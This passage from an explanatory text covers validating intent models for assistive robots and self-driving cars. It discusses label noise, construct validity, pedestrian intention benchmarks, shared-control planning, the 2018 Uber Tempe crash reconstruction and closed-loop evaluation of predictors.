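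Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' more hopeful theorem for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for relying on a condition that is hard to check. They also object that it measures error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close although they express opposite preferences, and rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart although they may express the same preference.

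These objections are serious, but Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case over a huge range of reward functions. In the café example, the builder went wrong only by considering rewards of about 1,000 that almost exactly cancel. With a discount factor of 0.989 instead of 0.98, those rewards would have to be about ten times larger to cause the same error. If the builder had limited every reward to between −10 and 10, the wrong discount factor could have changed the value of the café route by at most 0.1, far too little to outweigh the 5 for going straight home.

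Skalse and Abate accept that limits like this could avoid some of their negative results if the person's true reward function falls within them. A builder who infers a few numbers with known ranges is therefore probably in a better position than one who trains a large neural network to represent any reward function. But the ranges have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, and if they are too narrow, they exclude the right answer, just as the two-goal list excluded the lift.

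## Validating an intent model without ground truth

The builder of an intent model can't compare its answers with what people intended. Psychologists had the same problem measuring traits such as anxiety, because no instrument records how anxious someone really is. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to judge such measures. Some tests can be checked against a criterion, which is an outside record that everyone accepts. For example, an employer can compare aptitude test scores with how well people later do the job. When there is no adequate criterion, researchers write down what they would expect to observe if the measure worked, then check whether they observe it. A measure that passes many such checks has construct validity, where the construct is the unobserved quantity it is supposed to measure.

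In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a test is supposed to measure how prone people are to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt people's thinking, and 0.68 with another anxiety scale. A sceptic might suggest that the test really measures academic ambition. If it did, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims. If they hardly do, the sceptic's explanation becomes unlikely. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of expected relationships a nomological network.

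A network for a model of crossing intention might contain three predictions. The model should give higher probabilities to people who later say they wanted to cross, including those who gave up. More of the people with high probabilities should step out when a driver slows down. The probability should be lower when the same person stands in the same place to wait for a bus.

If one of these predictions fails, the model, the theory or the experiment may be wrong. For example, people who want to cross may not always go when a driver slows, or the driver may have slowed too little for anyone to notice. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory, provided they test the new version on fresh data. Without that test, researchers could explain away every failure.

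They also insist that researchers state their network, because people who use a word differently will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. While a car approaches, a woman who lets it pass and then crosses counts as intending to cross in PIE but not in PSI. A model that gets her intention right for one dataset will therefore get it wrong for the other.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow this advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

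### What a score means when some labels are wrong

Most builders test an intent model by comparing its answers with labels held out of training. Suppose there are two possible intentions, the model is right about 95% of people, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The model matches the label when both are right, which happens for 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of people, or when both are wrong, which happens for 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. It therefore scores 86%, while a perfect model would score 90%.

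A model that copied the annotators' answers, mistakes included, would score 100% but be right about only 90% of people. A builder who chose between the two models by score would pick the worse one.

If a is the model's real accuracy, e is the share of wrong labels and s is the score, then

s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, and so a = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

With s = 0.86 and e = 0.10, this gives a = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The correction works only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. For the copying model, the correction gives 0.90 / 0.80, or 112.5%, which is impossible, so the builder would at least notice the error. A model that copied most of the annotators' mistakes but scored 89% would get a corrected accuracy of 99%, which would look plausible.

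*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a condition under which a model's real accuracy is at least as high as its score. Among the people whose labels are wrong, the model must give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The model that is right 95% of the time meets this condition because its mistakes are unrelated to the labels, so its score of 86% understates its accuracy. The copying model is wrong about everyone who has a wrong label, so its score overstates its accuracy.

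A builder can't check the condition without knowing which labels are wrong, and training on the same annotators' labels makes the condition less likely to hold. In the bus-stop example, ten annotators labelled people as wanting to cross if they looked up the road. A network trained on the majority labels could learn the same rule and match nearly 100% of those labels, but correctly identify the intentions of only 70% of the people.

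Xu and colleagues also showed that agreement between annotators limits their possible accuracy. With more than a few annotators, average accuracy can't be much higher than the square root of the average agreement between pairs, as long as one annotator's being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The ten annotators at the bus stop would agree in about 90% of comparisons, which gives a limit of about 95%. Their actual accuracy was 68%, so the limit is informative only when agreement is low.

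Labeling errors that are unrelated to the case being labeled may be uncommon. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that decades of work in other fields suggest that errors follow patterns, though much machine-learning research treats them as random noise. For instance, some cases are harder to label than others, and some annotators are less reliable.

A second labeller can help find doubtful labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) took the labels for training and testing its model from the same generator, so both sets had the same kinds of error. The researchers had a language model from a different family relabel the 1,065 test items, and it agreed with the original labels on 96.5% of them. Measured against the original labels, the model being tested was wrong on 40% of the 37 disputed items but only 12% of the rest. A builder could have people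 check the disputed items first, though this would miss items on which both labellers made the same mistake.

### Predicting what people do somewhere new

Models A and B, introduced earlier with the latent-variable formula, both predicted that about 16 in 100 women at a roadside would step out, but they gave different estimates of how many meant to cross. Their predictions of how many would step out differed only if a driver slowed to a very low speed.

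Suppose a builder has a driver do this for 50 women, and 16 step out. Model A predicted 15 and Model B predicted 30, so the result favours Model A by nearly 3,000 to 1. Even a million recordings of the original situation would have favoured neither. Testing in new situations can therefore rule out a model that fits old recordings by combining the wrong number of intentions with the wrong behaviour, but not a rival that predicts the same actions everywhere, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

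Test situations have to be new to the model. Landry and Akhloufi (2026) write in *TrajFusionNet+* that many pedestrian models that do well on one dataset overfit to it and do worse on another. To encourage models that generalise, they train on PIE and JAAD together and test on each separately. This is harder than using one dataset throughout, but it doesn't show how a model would do in a new city, because both datasets are in the training data. A builder could instead hold out all the encounters at bus stops, or all those from one city, for testing.

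Another useful test is to compare the model with one that has the same inputs but no variable for intention. If the second model predicts behaviour in new places equally well, the intention variable may not be useful. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions of very different kinds of behaviour than to many successful predictions of similar behaviour. A model that predicts which pedestrians will step into the road, wave a driver on or walk back to the shop has passed a harder test than one that predicts stepping into the road on three similar streets.

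### Comparing labels from different sources

If observer labels and people's own reports both measure the same intention, they should agree. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also expect a measure of one thing to agree less with measures of other things, which they call discriminant validity.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several things, each with several methods, to test whether different measures of the same thing agree and whether measures of different things can be told apart. For example, interviewers could ask 300 pedestrians whether they had wanted to cross and how much of a hurry they were in, while viewers rated both from video. If the viewers' ratings of intention have a correlation of only 0.3 with the pedestrians' answers about intention, but 0.8 with the viewers' own ratings of hurry, the viewers are probably judging intention largely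 by how hurried people look.

This problem also occurs in AI benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 AI models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions, agreed with each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability did. One social bias benchmark produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. Labels can likewise agree because people made them in the same way. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) therefore calls for agreement between tests that different people have built independently.

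With three independent sources, a builder can even estimate how accurate each one is. Suppose interviews, viewers and a gaze-based classifier each label people as wanting to cross or not. Interviews and viewers agree about 74% of people, interviews and the classifier about 66%, and viewers and the classifier about 62%. If each source is equally likely to be wrong about either intention, and their mistakes are independent, then the interviews' accuracy, a, satisfies

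(2a − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1)(2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, which means the interviews are 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the viewers and 70% for the classifier.

With a fourth source, the builder can check the assumption that the sources' mistakes are independent by repeating the calculation for every set of three and seeing whether each source's estimated accuracy stays the same. In the experiments in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), the estimates were consistent when correlations between the classifiers' errors were small and inconsistent when they were large.

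But the check can fail when every source relies on the same cue. For any three of the bus-stop annotators, the calculation would give an accuracy of 95%, because it would treat looking up the road as the truth. So at least one source should use evidence that the others don't have, such as an interview or an assigned goal.

Agreement can also be suspiciously high. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question in a children's intelligence test if the answers correlated 0.95 with age, since some younger children should do better than some older ones. People often fail to do what they intend, so if the intent labels in a dataset match what people did 99% of the time, the labels probably describe the actions rather than the intentions.

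### Giving the same person a different goal

A model may base its predictions on the street rather than the person. Most people who stand at a zebra crossing want to cross, so a model could do well in ordinary tests by assigning everyone there a high probability of crossing. A builder can check for this by changing the person's goal and keeping everything else the same.

To test whether a model of pedestrian intent responds to behaviour or only to location, its builder can give people different goals at the same place. Suppose 60 volunteers each stand at the same kerb twice, in the same clothes, as the same car approaches. The builder asks them to cross when it is safe on one occasion and to wait for a bus on the other, in random order. If the model's average probability of an intention to cross is 70% when they are asked to cross and 68% when they are asked to wait, it is relying almost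 entirely on the place. If the averages are 75% and 35%, something about the volunteers' behaviour must be affecting it. The test compares two goals at one place because the model may reasonably give higher probabilities at a zebra crossing than elsewhere.

Cronbach and Meehl recommend interventions of this kind when it is hard to assess differences between people by other means. They also suggest checking whether results vary with things that shouldn't affect them, such as who gives a personality test. By the same reasoning, an intent model is less trustworthy if its output changes as much when a volunteer puts on a dark coat as when she changes her goal.

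If the model's output hardly changes when the goal does, the builder should check whether any model could have done better. One way is to train a new classifier on the assigned goals of 40 volunteers and test it on the other 20. If this classifier can distinguish the goals, the original model is missing information that the video contains. If it can't, the video may not show what people intend, as seemed to be the case for observers who watched someone reach for a cup.

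Success has its limits too, because the volunteers are following instructions, so interviews with people who chose for themselves are still necessary.

### Checking the probabilities

A planner needs to know how likely each intention is as well as which is most likely. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so of 1,000 people to whom it gives a 70% chance of wanting to cross, about 700 should want to. Checking calibration can reveal overconfidence, but the builder has to decide which frequencies to use.

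Actions are the easiest to count, but counting them can't show whether a model's probabilities for intentions are right. Two models could both match the original recordings perfectly even if one's estimate of the share of women who meant to cross was twice the other's.

Random errors in the labels can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives each person in a large group a 95% chance of wanting to cross, and 95% of them do. If 10% of the labels are wrong, only 86% of the group will be labeled "Cross". Lowering the model's prediction to 86% to match the labels would make it less accurate.

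Interviews can give more useful frequencies. At the bus stop, a network trained on the annotators' majority labels would assign a probability close to 100% that each person who looked up the road wanted to cross, but only 67% of them did. Measuring that share to within about five percentage points would take about 340 interviews with people from this group, but far fewer would show that the network's probabilities were too high.

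A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell people apart. If 30% of pedestrians want to cross, a model that gives everyone a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which pedestrians to brake for. A builder should also check how widely the probabilities vary, or use log-loss, which penalises both poor calibration and vague answers.

### Recovering intentions from simulated people

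A builder can test an intent model on simulated people, whose intentions, unlike those of real people, can be known for certain. The builder writes a program that picks an intention and acts on it, records what the program does, and checks whether the model can work out the intention from the recording. If the model can't, the software may have a bug, or the behaviour may not contain enough information to separate the possible intentions. It is better to find either problem before paying for interviews.

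Testing an intent model on simulated people gives weak evidence about real people, because the builder usually bases the simulation on the same assumptions as the model. Suppose a program simulates a man in a wheelchair heading for a door or a desk. If the program and the intent model both use a Boltzmann model with β = 1, then after three steps towards the door the intent model will give the door a probability of 95% and be right 95% of the time, even if no real wheelchair user has ever moved that way.

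The test is more informative when the simulation breaks the model's assumptions. If the program uses β = 0.3 and the model still assumes 1, the model will give the same 95% probability but be right only 71% of the time. The builder can also simulate people who change their minds, overlook an option or head for a lift that isn't on the list. The results show which wrong assumptions would cause the largest errors, but not which assumptions are wrong for real users.

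### Testing whether a proxy adds anything

Gaze, muscle activity and other proxies may help a model only if they contain information that the video doesn't. HumanCOIN assumes that its signals do, but doesn't test this. A builder can test it by training two models on the same recordings. One predicts the action from the observations alone, p(a | o), and the other also uses the proxy, p(a | o, m). If the second model predicts no better for people who weren't in the training data, the test gives no evidence that the proxy adds information.

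In the earlier example of a woman reaching for objects on a table, the best prediction without gaze is always a 20% chance that she will reach for the cup, and its average log-loss is 0.50. With gaze, the prediction is 40% when she looks at the cup and about 7% when she doesn't, and the average log-loss falls to 0.42.

That improvement depends on the video showing nothing useful. If it shows her head turning towards the cup, a model without the eye tracker may already predict almost as well. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) uses a similar comparison, which it calls a conditional contribution test, to find out whether a survey measure adds anything to those researchers already have.

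A model with more inputs can fit its training data better by chance, so the builder should compare the two models on people who were not in the training data. As a control, the builder can swap the proxy recordings between similar moments and train again. Any improvement that remains after the swap can't come from the woman's own gaze. The proxy must also be recorded before the action.

Even a real improvement in prediction doesn't show that the proxy reflects an intention. Muscles tense as a movement begins, so muscle activity might predict a reach only because the reach has already started. The builder can check this by predicting further ahead. If the advantage disappears for reaches more than a fifth of a second away, the signal probably reflects the start of the movement. If the advantage remains two seconds ahead, and the signal also changes when the builder assigns a different goal,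 intention is a more plausible explanation.

### How well pedestrian models estimate intention

Published scores for "intention" often measure how well a model predicts actions. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba found that researchers use the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" almost equally often, but nearly all of them mean predicting an action. To see how much the difference matters, they tested four models on both tasks using the PIE dataset.

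For intention, they divided the viewers' average scores into three equal ranges: no intention to cross, unsure, and intention to cross. For action, the models had to predict, one to three seconds ahead, whether the pedestrian would cross in front of the car. The table gives accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy rates in each category. The last row, calculated from the category sizes, is for a program that always gives the most common answer.

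| Model | Intention, accuracy | Intention, balanced accuracy | Action, accuracy | Action, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFGRU | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| PCPA | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| BiPed | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PedFormer | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Commonest answer every time | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

An intention accuracy of 0.76 is barely better than the 0.75 a program would get by always answering "intends to cross". Balanced accuracy is more informative, but the figures for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 0.33 with three categories and 0.50 with two. On intention, the models got 12% to 18% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 50% to 70% on action.

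The video shows what a pedestrian did, but the intention labels are viewers' opinions, and Rasouli and Kotseruba attribute the low scores partly to noise in those opinions. The viewers also saw about three seconds of video, while the models received half a second at a time, so the models may have lacked some of the viewers' evidence.

The models ranked differently on the two tasks. PedFormer, which relies mainly on how the pedestrian and the car are moving, was best at predicting actions by almost every measure. On intention, it had the highest balanced accuracy but the lowest ordinary accuracy. SFGRU, which uses images of the pedestrian and their pose, was worst at predicting actions but had the highest ordinary accuracy and the most consistent results on intention. Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that visual details such as posture probably matter more for intention. The different rankings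 are some evidence that the two sets of labels measure different things. But the scores are so close to those from always giving the same answer that they are little help in judging which model would be better at reading intentions.

The models' predictions also changed from one moment to the next. A stricter score counted a pedestrian as correct only if every prediction for them was correct. Under this score, balanced accuracy for intention fell to between 0.27 and 0.31, below the 0.33 for predicting the same intention for everyone. For action it was between 0.61 and 0.76. PIE gives each pedestrian only one intention label, so a model that correctly detected a change of mind would be marked wrong. But PSI's annotators rarely recorded such changes, so most of the switching was probably error.

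Rasouli and Kotseruba then trained PedFormer on both tasks together. It got both right for 63.0% of samples, only the intention for 10.9%, only the action for 22.6%, and neither for 3.5%. Overall, it was right about intention for 73.9% of samples and about action for 85.6%. If its successes on the two tasks were unrelated, it would get both right for 0.739 × 0.856 = 63% of samples, which matches the observed figure. Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that the tasks can complement each other, but this overlap gives no sign that getting the intention right helped the model with the action.

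The breakdown also implies that PedFormer correctly classified more than 90% of the samples labelled as intending to cross, about a third of those labelled as not intending to cross, and about 1% of those labelled as unsure.

Differences in how often people crossed may explain much of another of their results, which looks like stronger evidence that intention and action are different. As the car's speed rose from zero to over 30 kilometres an hour, PedFormer's average precision fell from 0.95 to 0.16 for action, but only from 0.51 to 0.44 for intention. Rasouli and Kotseruba take this as support for their view that other road users have little effect on what pedestrians intend. But average precision depends on how common crossing is. People crossed in 79% of the samples with a stationary car and in 4% of those with a fast one, so the average precision of random guesses about action would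 also have fallen, from about 0.79 to 0.04.

### Newer models with "intention" in their names

Researchers were still confusing intention prediction with action prediction in 2025 and 2026. Landry and Akhloufi's model of "crossing intention", *TrajFusionNet* (2025), predicts whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later, and so does their 2026 model. Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, report an accuracy of 0.92 on PIE for predicting what they call an intention to cross, but they score the predictions against whether people crossed. Their 0.92 should therefore be compared with the action scores in the table, the best of which is 0.89, rather than with the 0.76 for intention.

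Other recent work also defines intention by movement. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) labels people in virtual reality as intending to "cross" or "yield" according to how long they walk above a certain speed in the next second. *GRAVA* (2026) includes a set of questions about driving scenes. One is about a pedestrian's current intention, and its answer is that the pedestrian is walking across the crossing.

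*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) labels pedestrians filmed at night by whether they crossed. People who watched the clips predicted this correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Some of the viewers' mistakes may have involved pedestrians who wanted to cross but never got the chance, because the labels don't distinguish them from pedestrians who didn't want to cross.

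*ACIT* (2025) describes a pedestrian who stands at the roadside, looks towards the car and hesitates to cross. The label is "no crossing", so the paper credits its own model with predicting the intention correctly and counts an older model's prediction of "crossing" as a mistake. But the pedestrian may have wanted to cross, in which case the older model was right about the intention.

PIE's figures show how much this scoring could penalise a model that did estimate intention. Suppose a model perfectly reproduced the viewers' judgements of all 1,842 pedestrians. If a benchmark scored it on who crossed in front of the car, it would be right about the 512 who wanted to cross and did, and the 430 who didn't want to and didn't. It would be wrong about the 898 who wanted to cross but didn't do so in front of the car, and about two others. Its accuracy would be 51%, while a program that predicted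 nobody would ever cross would get 72%.

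## How intent errors reach planning and control

An intent model normally passes its output to a planner, the software that decides what a wheelchair, car or robot arm does next. How much harm an error does depends on how the planner uses the output. In the earlier example, a man in a wheelchair moved three steps towards a door, and a model that assumed β = 1 gave the door a probability of 0.95. If his true β is 0.3, the probability should have been 0.71.

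### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the wheelchair can either drive the man to the door or wait for more evidence. Driving him there has no penalty if he wants the door and a penalty of 10 if he wants the desk, because he has to turn round and come back. Waiting has a penalty of 1 in either case. If p is the probability that he wants the door, driving has an expected penalty of 10(1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.90.

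The wheelchair drives at an estimated probability of 0.95, with an expected cost of 0.47. The true probability is 0.71, so the average cost is actually 2.9, nearly three times the cost of waiting. Over 100 such occasions, the predicted total cost is 47 and the actual total is about 290. The total for waiting every time would have been 100.

Both values of β make the door the most likely goal, so the two models would score the same on a test that counts correct guesses. They differ only in confidence, which determines when the wheelchair moves. With β = 0.3, the wheelchair would wait until the man had taken eight more steps towards the door than away from it.

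The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the true β is 1 and the builder assumes 0.3, the wheelchair waits, with a penalty of 1, when driving would have had an expected penalty of 0.47. This mistake adds about 0.5 to the expected penalty each time, compared with 1.9 for the overconfident one. But these figures depend on the penalties assigned to each outcome. If the penalty for a wrong trip were 2 instead of 10, driving would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.50. Both models would then drive, so the builder's mistake about β wouldn't change what the wheelchair did. The accuracy an intent model needs therefore depends on the consequences of its mistakes, which a mathematical limit on the error in an inferred reward function, such as the one Hong and colleagues derived, doesn't measure.

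### Committing to one goal, or sharing control

The simplest planner picks the most likely goal and treats it as certain. It would drive the man to the door whether the probability that he wants to go there is 0.95, 0.71 or 0.51, although at 0.51 the expected cost is 4.9. Because the planner ignores the intent model's confidence, better calibration would not help.

A planner can instead mix its own plan with the person's commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this policy blending and write it as

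robot's action = (1 − α)U + αP

Here U is the user's command, P is the action the robot would take to reach the goal it has predicted, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. They propose making α depend on how good the prediction is.

Suppose the man pushes his joystick towards the desk at one metre a second, and the wheelchair predicts that he wants the door, in the opposite direction. If α is 0.3, he moves towards the desk at 0.4 metres a second. If α is 0.71, he moves towards the door at about the same speed, against his command. If α is 0.5, the two commands cancel out and he stops.

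Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can escape such a standstill by giving a different command, except in contrived cases such as a robot that always opposes the user with exactly equal strength. The proof does not guarantee that the user can control where the wheelchair goes. If α is 1, the wheelchair keeps moving, but it could carry the man to the door whatever he did with the joystick.

The confidence measure also matters, because a confidence score may not be a probability. In their experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa calculated confidence as 1 − d/D, with a minimum of zero, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a distance set by the designer. If D is one metre and two cups are 20 and 25 centimetres away, their scores are 0.80 and 0.75. These can't be the probabilities of two competing goals, because they add up to more than one, so they aren't comparable with the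 0.90 threshold, which is a probability. Dragan and Srinivasa mention a calibrated probability as an alternative.

### What wrong help cost eight users

The experiment tested how strongly a robot should help when it may be wrong about the user's goal. Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a motion tracker. Each student had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks, the researchers told the robot the goal. In the other half, the robot assumed that the student wanted the nearest object, so its prediction was wrong until the student got close to the correct one.

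Each student tried two kinds of help. Timid help increased with the robot's confidence but never took over completely. Aggressive help took over as soon as the confidence passed a threshold.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall, but the robot was wrong in half of the tasks by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. Together, the 19.4-second difference and the 16% threshold imply that aggressive help in this experiment saved roughly 9 seconds when the robot was right and lost roughly 48, about five times as much, when it was wrong.

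The 16% is a rough guide at best, since it comes from eight people and from mistakes they could correct by reaching further. It also averages over tasks of different difficulty. When the prediction was right, every student was faster with aggressive help if the object was hard to reach. If it was easy to reach, the two kinds of help took about the same time, and some students preferred timid help, though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), a later article by the same researchers, concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user.

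### Averaging over the possible goals

Both approaches so far start from a single predicted goal. A planner can also consider all of them. For each action r that it could take, it works out the value of that action for a person with each intention, then weights the values by the probabilities:

value of r = Σ p(z | o) Q(o, r, z)

A planner that averages over goals takes the action with the highest total. This works well when different goals call for the same action. Suppose the wheelchair's list of goals contains the door, the lift beyond the door, and the desk behind the man. After two steps towards the door, with β = 1, the door and the lift each have a probability of 47% and the desk has 6%. A planner that needs one goal to pass 90% would wait. The averaging planner would start driving, because driving forward is right for both the door and the lift, so its expected cost is only about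 0.6. At the door, it would wait for the man to decide, because stopping and going on would each be wrong about half the time.

Q is difficult to calculate exactly because the planner should account for what it will learn later. A common shortcut, hindsight optimisation, assumes that the person's goal will become known straight after the next action. This makes the calculation manageable, but the planner then assigns no value to pausing or asking a question just to find out what the person wants.

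In published comparisons, people using this method reached their goals faster and with less input than people using systems that predicted one goal and then acted on it. When people and robots worked side by side, the method also reduced idle time and collisions.

A planner that averages over goals still depends on the intent model. If the list has only the door and the desk, and the builder has wrongly set β to 1, the planner compares 0.47 with 1 and drives, as before. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) points out that when there is only one possible goal, confidence is always 1, so aggressive blending and hindsight optimisation do the same thing. It also notes that an existing implementation assumes users try to reduce the straight-line distance to their goal, which is unreasonable when an obstacle is in the way. Someone steering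 round a table would seem to be heading somewhere else.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour in the right-hand lane, and there was no pedestrian crossing where she was walking. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software had predicted.

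The software estimated her intention partly from how it classified her. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then assigned a goal typical for that class in that place. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.

The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one. Whenever it changed an object's class, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions.

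| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
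| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. But each time the software changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was moving across the lanes. When a class lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assigned her a goal along the road. It could not represent a "vehicle" or "bicycle" that intended to walk across, just as the wheelchair's model could not represent a man going to the lift when its list included only the door and the desk.

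A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would probably have let the car stop in time. The car was then about 74 metres from where it hit her. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared without treating the situation as an emergency. Building up to that rate gradually, as its rules required, the car would have stopped in about 42 metres.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had predicted that she would be in the car's path, but avoiding her would have taken harder braking than those limits allowed. The designers worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to brake, but only gradually, because the designers had not allowed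 it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. The car hit her at about 63 kilometres an hour.

The one-second delay, like the wheelchair's 0.90 threshold, reflects a judgment about how much harm each kind of error does. The designers judged that unnecessary hard braking was bad enough to justify waiting, and they relied on the operator to respond when the hazard was real. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before. The NTSB also criticised the company for rarely checking on its operators and for removing the second person who used to ride in each car.

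Still, the delay probably mattered less than the earlier predictions. If the car had started braking within its normal limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at roughly 56 kilometres an hour instead of 63. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

Wrong predictions of this kind have continued to cause crashes, though with less serious results. In February 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

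### Good prediction scores and bad driving

Most researchers evaluate predictors with open-loop tests, which compare predictions with recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the predictions control a vehicle or device, and people respond to what it does. A predictor can do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop ones.

A path predictor can score well on open-loop tests and still make a self-driving car drive dangerously, partly because the scores average over many moments when nothing important happens. *PLOP* (2020), which describes such a predictor, gives the example of one that ignores traffic lights. An open-loop test would penalise it only in the few frames where the car should be about to brake. If that were 10 frames in 1,000, the predictor could be right in 99% of frames, and a car following its predictions could still drive through every red light.

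The tests also differ in whether other road users can react to the car. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, explain that a car's predictions affect how it drives, which affects how others move and therefore what the car has to predict next. In a recording, the predictor can't affect how others move. The paper calls this difference the dynamics gap.

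One study tested eight predictors in a traffic simulator, each with two planners. A simple planner treated each prediction as certain, while the other accounted for uncertainty and for how other road users would react. Prediction error was the average distance between road users' predicted and actual positions. The driving score combined safety (how rarely the car came within a metre of another road user), average speed and smoothness.

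Prediction error on recorded data had no significant relationship with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better, though this could have been chance. When Tran and colleagues measured the same kind of error while each predictor was controlling the car, smaller errors went with better driving for both planners. They calculate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simple planner and 70.3% with the more sophisticated one.

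Those percentages are less exact than they look, because each correlation rests on only eight predictors. The method also measures each possible cause separately. With the simple planner, allowing for predictors that offer several possible paths would account for another 70%, so the effects must overlap and the percentages cannot be added together. The main finding is more secure because it held for two very different planners.

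The time available for planning also mattered. Tran and colleagues ran the simulator in real time, then slowed it down to give the car up to 30 times as long to plan each move.

| Predictor | Seconds per prediction | Driving score in real time | Driving score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM, a neural network | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
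| LaneGCN, a neural network that uses maps | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Social KNN, which looks up similar past cases | 0.248 | 0.530 | 0.677 |

Of the predictors in the table, the one that assumes everyone will keep moving as they are produced the best driving in real time. It does not model intentions, but it leaves the planner almost all of the available time. With more time, one neural network did slightly better. Anyone adding an intent model to a car should therefore measure its running time, since a slightly better prediction may not be worth the planning time it uses. However, all the road users were simulated, and they may be easier than real ones to predict from their current speed.

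### Scoring the decision instead of the prediction

If prediction error is a poor guide to driving, a builder can instead measure how much the error harmed the decision. One such measure is regret, which is lost reward, as in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, measured here against the best action in hindsight. If the wheelchair drives forward because it predicts that the man wants the door, but he wants the lift, the prediction is wrong. The regret so far is still zero, because forward was also the right way to the lift. If he wants the desk, the same prediction leads to a regret of 10.

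Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, use regret to find the prediction errors that matter, but they worry that rewards in different situations may not be comparable. In one simulated scene, a car expected a stopped truck to pull away, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction. Ordinary regret was 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve. They therefore convert the rewards into probabilities, using the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann model, and subtract the probability of the action taken from that of the best action. The difference was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

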